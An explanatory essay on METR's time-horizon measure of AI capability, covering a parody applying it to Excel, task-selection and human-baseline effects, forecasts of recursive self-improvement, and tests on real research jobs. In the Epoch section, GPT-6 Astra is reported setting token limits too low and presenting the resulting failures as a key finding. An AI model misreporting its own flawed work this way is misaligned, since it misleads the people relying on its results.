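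*METR Time Horizon 2.0*, a parody posted on a web forum in 2026, quantifies the objection by applying METR's method to Microsoft Excel on 23 tasks. The tasks included grocery receipts, payroll, a loan schedule with 360 payments, statistics on 500 blood-pressure readings, the inversion of a 200 × 200 matrix and two simulations. The human times were for someone with pencil, paper, a printed statistical table and at most a four-function calculator. Nobody would agree to be timed on the longest tasks, so the author guessed those times. The author did not count the time a person spent typing the data into Excel.

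Excel succeeded on 19 tasks. It failed one because it treats 1900 as a leap year, a bug that Microsoft keeps for compatibility with the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3. The matrix inversion overflowed, and a ledger of 2.5 million rows exceeded the worksheet limit of 1,048,576. A fourth task supposedly failed because the typist developed a repetitive strain injury at row 14,203.

Fitting METR's curve to these results gives Excel an 80% horizon of 6.5 hours and a 50% horizon of 54 working weeks. The best language model on METR's chart at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, had an 80% horizon of about three hours.

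Excel's 50% horizon is about 330 times its 80% horizon, while for GPT-5 the ratio is about 5.5. In METR's formula, these ratios mean that each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by about 15% for Excel and 43% for GPT-5. Excel's odds fall so slowly because its failures have little to do with task length. For instance, the leap-year bug can cause an error in a ten-second task.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how to calculate a horizon from the curve for any success rate. At 99% success, Excel's horizon would be about three hundredths of a second. The curve also predicts that Excel will fail about 6% of one-minute tasks. Neither figure is believable for a program that adds up receipts correctly all day, so the curve describes Excel poorly.

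The choice of tasks matters even more. Excel completed both simulations, which were among the longest tasks, and each long success makes the curve flatter. The parody's author recalculated the horizons without them, and again with an invented third simulation:

| Tasks in the suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No simulations | 3.8 working weeks | 3.6 hours |
| Two simulations | 54.3 working weeks | 6.5 hours |
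| Three simulations | 436 working weeks | 11.3 hours |

The 50% horizon grows about 115-fold from the first row to the last, although Excel hasn't changed at all.

METR's own figures are much more stable. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Estimates for some older models changed by about half.

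A few tasks can still strongly affect a model's horizon. Most progress at the frontier in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in that range. The parody's author adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

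The parody also compares scores from two different sets of tasks. Excel would fail METR's three-second question about which file is a shell script, because it can't read the question. On the parody's 23 tasks, a current language model that can run Python would probably beat Excel, since Python has no row limit and handles the year 1900 correctly. If the model got all 23 right, its horizon on that suite would be infinite, because a curve fitted only to successes never falls to 50%. Using the same tasks for both systems would therefore rank them sensibly, but their horizons would still be absurd unless the human times changed too.

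### Which tools does the person get?

One of the simulations follows 10,000 possible futures for a retirement fund, month by month for 40 years. The parody's author estimated that a person with a 20-sided die and a printed table would take 115,000 minutes, or about 48 working weeks, to do this by hand. But 10,000 futures of 480 months each require 4.8 million random draws. To finish in 115,000 minutes, the person would have to make a draw, look up the return and update the balance about every 1.4 seconds.

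At a more realistic 30 seconds per draw, the simulation would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years. So the guess that looks most exaggerated is probably far too low. An experiment to correct it would be hard to run, because nobody is going to work on the task for that long.

Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's 2025 paper, argued in the parody's comments that the fair comparison for the longest tasks is a programmer with a reasonably fast computer, who would need an hour or two. The table shows three costs for the retirement simulation, using the wage of $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues based on the average salary of a Google engineer. The spreadsheet user's time is an assumption that allows for setting up the formulas, since Excel itself took only 51 seconds.

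| Who does the simulation | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person with pencil, paper, dice and a basic calculator | 1,917 hours | About $275,000 |
| A programmer with a computer | 1 to 2 hours | $144 to $287 |
| A spreadsheet user | Half an hour | $72 |

The choice of tools changes the task's length by a factor of a thousand or more. By comparison, METR estimates that its other conventions for human times, such as how to average them, could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

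Kwa also argued that the longest tasks have little economic value, because nobody would have paid anyone to do them by hand even in 1985. That argument works well for the simulations and the matrix inversion, but less well for payroll, which people were once paid to do by hand. The argument about tools covers both cases. Someone who runs a payroll today has a computer, so the hours a clerk once needed don't measure how much work a machine would replace now.

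The parody's chart labels the system Excel 1.0, but the test must have used a modern version, since the original worksheet held only 16,384 rows. Kwa disputed the claim that automatic scoring limits a test suite to tasks Excel can do, because reasoning questions can be scored automatically and Excel can't answer them. Kwa agreed that task lengths and a system's overall success rate largely predict its horizon, but didn't consider this a major flaw. Kwa also thought that an AI had written almost the entire post, but the post's arguments about task choice and human times don't depend on who wrote them. The post praises METR for publishing its data and caveats.

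Even if METR gives people and models the same tools, it must still choose which tools to allow. Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts in which someone had used forbidden AI tools. If METR allowed those tools, people would probably finish many tasks sooner, and the models' horizons would get shorter. Banning them keeps the scale steadier as AI improves. But a time horizon then compares AI with people who have computers but no AI assistant, just as the parody compares Excel with people who have calculators but no spreadsheet.

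The choice of human baseline can matter just as much for reliability as for speed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing a model's success rate with people's instead of with a fixed 50%, so that the horizon is the task length at which the two curves cross. Using this method, the follow-up *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at more than 800,000 years. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, the figure would be 35.9 minutes. When the two curves are close together, a small change in either can move the crossing point far.

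### A thousand one-hour problems

Another METR rule would shorten the retirement simulation. A task has to be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is therefore a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching a ten-million-word text for one fact doesn't count as a long task either, because many people could each search a section.

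The 10,000 futures in the retirement simulation are independent, and each takes 11.5 minutes at the parody's pace. By METR's rule, the simulation counts as an 11.5-minute task done 10,000 times, followed by some sorting of the results.

Other calculations are harder to divide. The table compares the total work with the longest chain of steps that must happen in order.

| Calculation | Total work | Longest chain |
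|---|---|---|
| Retirement simulation | 4.8 million monthly steps | 480 months |
| Inverting a 200 × 200 matrix, usual method | About 8 million multiplications | 200 rounds |
| Loan schedule | 360 payments | 360 payments |

In the matrix inversion, each round depends on the results of the previous one, but thousands of people could share the roughly 40,000 multiplications within a round. They would have to exchange results 200 times, so it's debatable whether this counts as a trivial split.

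If the bank rounds the interest to the nearest cent each month, the work on the loan schedule can't be divided among several people, because nobody can calculate payment 200 without the exact balance left by payment 199. If each payment takes two minutes with a basic calculator, the schedule takes 12 hours, whether one person works on it or a hundred.

The schedule therefore passes METR's test, and it can be any length. With daily payments for a century, it would take about 30 working weeks by hand, but the program would be the same few lines with a larger number in the loop. METR's rule on divisible work removes the retirement simulation from the top of Excel's chart, but it doesn't resolve the calculator objection for calculations like this one. Giving people equal tools does, because a person with Python would finish either schedule in minutes.

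### Steps that somebody has to choose

METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Debugging and the loan schedule are both long chains of steps, but somebody can write down every step of the loan calculation in advance and run it in a loop, whereas in debugging each result affects what to try next.

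In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, compared multiplying 67 by 34 on paper with solving a simple differential equation. The two may take a similar amount of time for people who can do them, but far fewer people can solve the equation. David Rein, a METR researcher, replied that METR wants its measure to leave out the expertise a task needs, because other benchmarks already measure that. METR is trying to explain why models that solve olympiad problems can still fail at ordinary jobs such as booking a flight. Rein suggested that the measure is closer to "the number of actions" a task requires, but warned that this is hard to define.

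Counting actions would favour Excel, which performs millions of them in the retirement simulation. Counting decisions would be closer to what METR wants to measure, since Excel's user makes those when writing the formulas. Nobody has a reliable way to count decisions, so the time a person takes with a computer is a practical substitute. The computer does most of the mechanical steps, and the person spends much of the remaining time deciding what to do.

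*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* similarly distinguishes tasks with many steps from tasks with hard steps. METR's eight-hour task of speeding up a trading program has both more steps and harder ones than its three-second question. But it's much easier to invent a long task than a hard one. A video game with fifty levels takes longer to program than one with two, though the later levels may need no new ideas. If the longest tasks in a suite are long mainly because they have more steps, models could reach longer horizons by making fewer slips, without getting better at hard problems.

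*The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that time is a poor measure of difficulty even for work that people do with great skill. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. If time measured difficulty, Amundsen's achievement would be three fifths as hard as Shannon's. The essay's other examples include digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel and factoring the first trillion digits of pi.

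One commenter replied that digging and factoring are repetitive, unlike the tasks that matter for scientific progress. The commenter preferred another of the essay's examples, persuading a hostile leader to end a war, because it requires trying an approach, learning from the response and changing the plan. This answers the canal and factoring examples, but Shannon's work and Amundsen's voyage weren't repetitive, and they still don't fit on one scale.

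Another commenter defended METR's trend as an observed regularity that can be useful without a theory of difficulty. That argument reasonably supports using the trend to predict results on similar tasks. It gives much less support for applying a horizon measured on one kind of work to another, as the parody does when it puts Excel and language models on one chart.

### Would a thousand-year horizon mean superintelligence?

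Kwa and colleagues argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have an infinite horizon. An AI system that could complete every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, would never fall below that rate, however long the task. They add that such a system would not have to be arbitrarily capable. If they are right and AGI ever arrives, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

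The 2025 forecast *AI 2027* used a curve of this kind. It started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time. In a detailed criticism of the forecast, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. The doubling times add up to

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

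The starting horizon doesn't appear in this sum, so the curve would reach infinity after 45 months even if it began at a nanosecond.

titotal also rejected the idea that AGI implies an infinite horizon. A thousand-year task would be one that takes an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years, with full internet access but no help from other people or language models. According to titotal, an AI that could do such tasks 80% of the time would be a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human.

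One reply was that the AI should get as much time as the graduate, and that if both take a thousand years, the AI is no more a superintelligence than the graduate is. The critics answered that a forecast can't use this reading and also treat long horizons as the cause of rapid progress, because an AI that needs centuries to finish its work can't speed up research in 2029.

Which side is right depends on how fast the AI works. An AI that finished the graduate's thousand years of work in a month would be extraordinary, even if the graduate could do every step, but one that took the full thousand years might be quite ordinary. Both would have the same time horizon, because it records only how long the work takes a human.

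Both sides also assume that the graduate has a computer. If the graduate had to work by hand, the arithmetic library that multiplies million-digit numbers would already have a horizon of more than a thousand years.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret, because METR counts only the times of people who succeed. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, but calling it a seven-year task ignores the many skilled mathematicians who tried and failed. An AI that solved half of all such problems would be better at them than any mathematician, so even a ten-year horizon on these tasks could be superhuman.

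It isn't clear what a years-long horizon would mean for more ordinary projects. As METR pointed out in its January note, most tasks that take people months involve working with others, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or only with regular feedback from a manager. METR had no tasks that could test which.

### When does human time track difficulty?

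On METR's original suite, the time a task took humans was a good guide to how hard it was for AI systems. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the models' average success rate on a task and the logarithm of human time. The average correlation between two models' results was lower, at 0.73.

Longer tasks aren't always harder for models. METR's January note mentions SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and the note's author didn't know why. On METR's own suite, Nguyen and Fithian found little increase in difficulty as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks of equal length also vary in difficulty, and *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that ignoring this variation makes METR's 80% horizons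 about ten times too long.

Human time is most likely to track difficulty when:

- people have the tools they would normally use, and the AI system has the same ones;
- the work can't be divided into independent pieces;
- the later steps depend on decisions made along the way, so nobody could replace them with a short loop;
- the tasks come from one kind of work, and nobody chose them to suit a particular system;
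- several people have finished the task, so its length is a measurement and not a guess.

The retirement simulation fails all five conditions. METR's 56-minute data-conversion task comes much closer to meeting them, since the person has a computer and must work out the rules. The evidence for METR's longest tasks is weaker, because most of their human times are estimates. METR also mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, and it acknowledges in its January note that this could bias the selection.

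## What does a long time horizon say about general capability?

A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can finish self-contained work when software can check the result, but much weaker evidence that it can finish other work of the same length. On METR's mostly technical tasks, the leading models now have a 50% horizon of about a work week. But when OpenAI's agents work without help on the company's own research, they finish slightly less than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

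METR says on its results page that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it graded the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes a stream of posts that use METR's chart to suggest AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, but METR rejects this reading.

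### Nine benchmarks in 2025

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks from scores that others had already published. Some were multiple-choice tests, so METR added an allowance for guessing to its usual curve:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, *c* is 0.25, so a model gets 62.5% of the questions right at its horizon rather than 50%.

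Many benchmarks have only one published overall score per model, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon *h* and the slope *β*. For these benchmarks, METR assumed that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, the average on its own suite, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

This can produce horizons far longer than any task tested. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 4 minutes and the other half take 16. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of 8 minutes. A model that scores 90% gets a horizon of about two hours, although no task takes longer than 16 minutes. If the odds of failure actually rise 3.3-fold each time task length doubles, the same 90% means a horizon of only 38 minutes. METR warned that many of its horizons were extrapolations of this kind. Some of the human times were also rough. For one set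 of maths problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself on practice questions.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest maths, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

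Those levels are now out of date, but the gaps between them are still informative. Computer use was 50-fold behind programming, which is 5.6 doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months. Some of that gap may have come from poor tools. OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, attributed 75% of the failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Self-driving, unlike computer use, was also improving more slowly. Its horizon grew about 1.5-fold a year, while the horizon for contest maths grew about 16-fold.

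Video length had little to do with how hard the questions were. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about a long video often takes no more steps than one about a short video. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, each doubling of length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The Excel parody's horizon of 54 working weeks would fail that test, because each doubling multiplied Excel's odds of failure by only about 1.18.

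Recent comparisons by subject tend to use scores rather than time horizons, and models are still uneven across subjects. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and also calculates versions for particular subjects. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the maths version but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

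*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A ranking by time horizon, if measured mainly on software tasks, could therefore put a different model first.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a 300-digit sum

Mathematics also provides the clearest example of how calculation differs from reasoning. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from an easily described set, lie on one straight line. Their positions determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average spacing. Programs have checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many, so no amount of checking can prove the conjecture.

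Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the conjecture in November 2026, yet Claude models still make arithmetic mistakes that programs don't. Claude Opus 5.5 got four of Mohsenvand's sums of 300- and 1,000-digit numbers wrong, though one line of Python adds such numbers correctly. The programs that checked the zeros calculated far more reliably than any language model, but none of them could have suggested a strategy for a proof. How reliably a system does arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of its general ability.

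METR can't place the Riemann hypothesis on its scale, which measures tasks by how long they take people, because nobody had finished a proof in 167 years. Any estimate would be a guess at how long the people who failed to find a proof would have needed.

This is limited evidence of general capability, though. A person and a model produced the proof together, so it doesn't measure what the model can do alone. The proof is also an extreme case of work with a checkable result, since Lean accepts or rejects every step.

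Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the results on tasks without an automatic check.

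### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR included such tasks in its November 2026 update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

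According to the same summary, models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". That progress is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of useful designs, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful, perhaps because it is competent but not worth running.

Results like these are slow to collect because an experienced researcher has to read every proposed evaluation, whereas a program can score a thousand coding attempts overnight. Two researchers may also disagree about the same evaluation. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

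Karpathy's point about verifiable tasks would explain the gap, because models get far more practice at coding and maths than at choosing a research direction. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures had sped up since companies began releasing reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

METR distinguishes between the two kinds of work in its conclusions. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it probably couldn't.

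### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

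A model can score 65% and still rarely finish a job. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. It would need to meet each one about 93% of the time to have an even chance of meeting them all. Real requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models mostly met the easier ones.

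GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The mistake was in the set-up, so perfect arithmetic wouldn't have prevented the wrong conclusion. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style, but it put so much information into a graphic that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer, by contrast, produced a clean, simple chart.

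*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and found that none met the standard for employees.

This result is less discouraging than it looks because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing it even as they take over more of the work. Such a test is better for identifying what is still hard for models than for measuring how much of the job remains.

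### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has data on far more tasks. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is not equivalent to a time horizon of several days on METR's measure, because METR's models work without human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the text OpenAI's agents wrote.

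OpenAI published newer figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a trained model. If the 50% horizon on this work is a little under three hours, it is about one-fourteenth of a work week.

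The writer Ramez Naam argues that such figures discredit the best-known forecasts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes internal data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam compares these with METR-style horizons at 80% success:

| Comparison at 80% success | OpenAI's internal tasks | Google's internal tasks |
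|---|---|---|
| METR-style horizon for the same model | 33 times longer | 41 times longer |
| METR-style horizon of the leading model on September 1 | 133 times longer | 177 times longer |
| Original *AI 2027* forecast | 111 times longer | 114 times longer |

In Naam's comparison, the leading model has a horizon of 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 26.7 hours is converted from an ECI score rather than measured by METR, which adds another source of error.

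Much of the gap could come from whose time is measured. METR bases its horizons on how long a task takes a capable newcomer, and newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, a task estimated at 12 minutes might take a newcomer between one and 3.6 hours. That would shrink the gap from 33-fold to between twofold and sevenfold.

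Impossible requests also affect the horizon, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Suppose 15% of the staff's requests are impossible, because they are too vague or the idea can't work. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On METR's curve with a *β* of 0.8, this alone makes the 80% horizon almost six times shorter.

Uneven ability across tasks, such as checking training runs and writing inference code, also lowers the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon.

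OpenAI's measurements are rough as well. In the September data, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, the human times were estimates, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

The popular reading of the chart is still wrong, because vague requests and uneven ability are part of real work. An employer who gave a model day-long tasks and expected it to succeed at four in five would be disappointed. Naam's evidence for that is strong, but it is weaker evidence that METR's chart is wrong, since METR states that it measures self-contained tasks.

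### Levels and growth rates

People can take the trend seriously and still accept that there is a large gap between benchmarks and real work. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending, but in November the rate was still about the same.

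At that rate, a 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, or 18 months, and a 133-fold gap to about seven doublings, or just over two years. If horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on benchmarks, the gaps that critics point to mean only that horizons on real work will reach a given length that much later.

The argument fails if AI improves more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, as it did at self-driving. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes must double 7.6 times to reach a 40-hour work week. That takes a little over two years at one doubling every 3.6 months, but more than seven years at one doubling a year. METR acknowledged in its nine-benchmark comparison that it didn't know whether time horizons on real tasks differed from those on benchmarks by a constant factor or in how fast they grew. It found no kind of work in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but apart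 from self-driving it had looked only at benchmarks.

Naam thinks the rates differ. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is the right kind of evidence, but four months is short, and the tasks changed during the year. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level work. If researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability does.

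Gregory Lewis objects to measuring how fast capability grows. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, whereas an extra degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. METR's own data support the objection, since Nguyen and Fithian found that the same tenfold growth in a horizon can reflect very different amounts of improvement.

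The trend is still useful for some purposes despite the objection. Someone who wants to know when models will be able to finish month-long software tasks can extrapolate task length, measured in hours of human work, without defining a unit of capability. But the trend doesn't show that general capability doubles every few months.

Some researchers measure the speed of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this one of the most important questions in the world and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive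 self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

This conclusion also assumes that progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Part of the evidence for the doubling is faster progress on the ECI, which combines benchmarks. OpenAI points out that the work agents do worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time. If AI made 80% of research ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would be only 3.6 times faster. Further improvement on the 80% would then help very little, and the outcome would depend on tasks like choosing what to study. However, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and research can speed up a great deal while people are still needed.

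### Better ways to report a horizon

The easiest improvement is to state which tools the model and the people had. For instance, a report could say that both had a Python interpreter and internet access, but that the people had no AI assistant. Readers would then see that Excel's horizon comes from a comparison with people using pencil and paper. The report should also mention any human help during the task, because a success rate that includes tasks a researcher rescued halfway through is harder to interpret than OpenAI's 46%.

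Scores with and without running code are both worth publishing for calculations, exam questions and other work that a model can do entirely in text. We would learn little from a score without running code on most long software tasks, because running and testing programs is part of the work.

A separate horizon for each kind of work would be more informative than a single figure, but expensive to measure. Splitting the January 2026 suite's 31 longest tasks evenly among software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity would leave about ten in each group, so one or two faulty tasks could change a result substantially. METR suggests that a plain percentage score may be more useful where human time barely predicts success, as with videos. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with every horizon to show how closely difficulty follows human time. These plots take almost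 no extra work once the data exist, and they matter most when a suite adds much longer tasks.

Employers and forecasters want to know how much sooner work gets done with AI. Measured speed-up comes closest to showing this, but it is easy to measure badly. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month on record, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the increase can't all be credited to AI. A better study would compare similar projects with and without AI and time them from the first idea to a usable result.

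Outsiders also need to see the evidence. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information for its assessment, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying this material could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Researchers at both organisations could see the redacted material but were still unsure how to interpret much of it.
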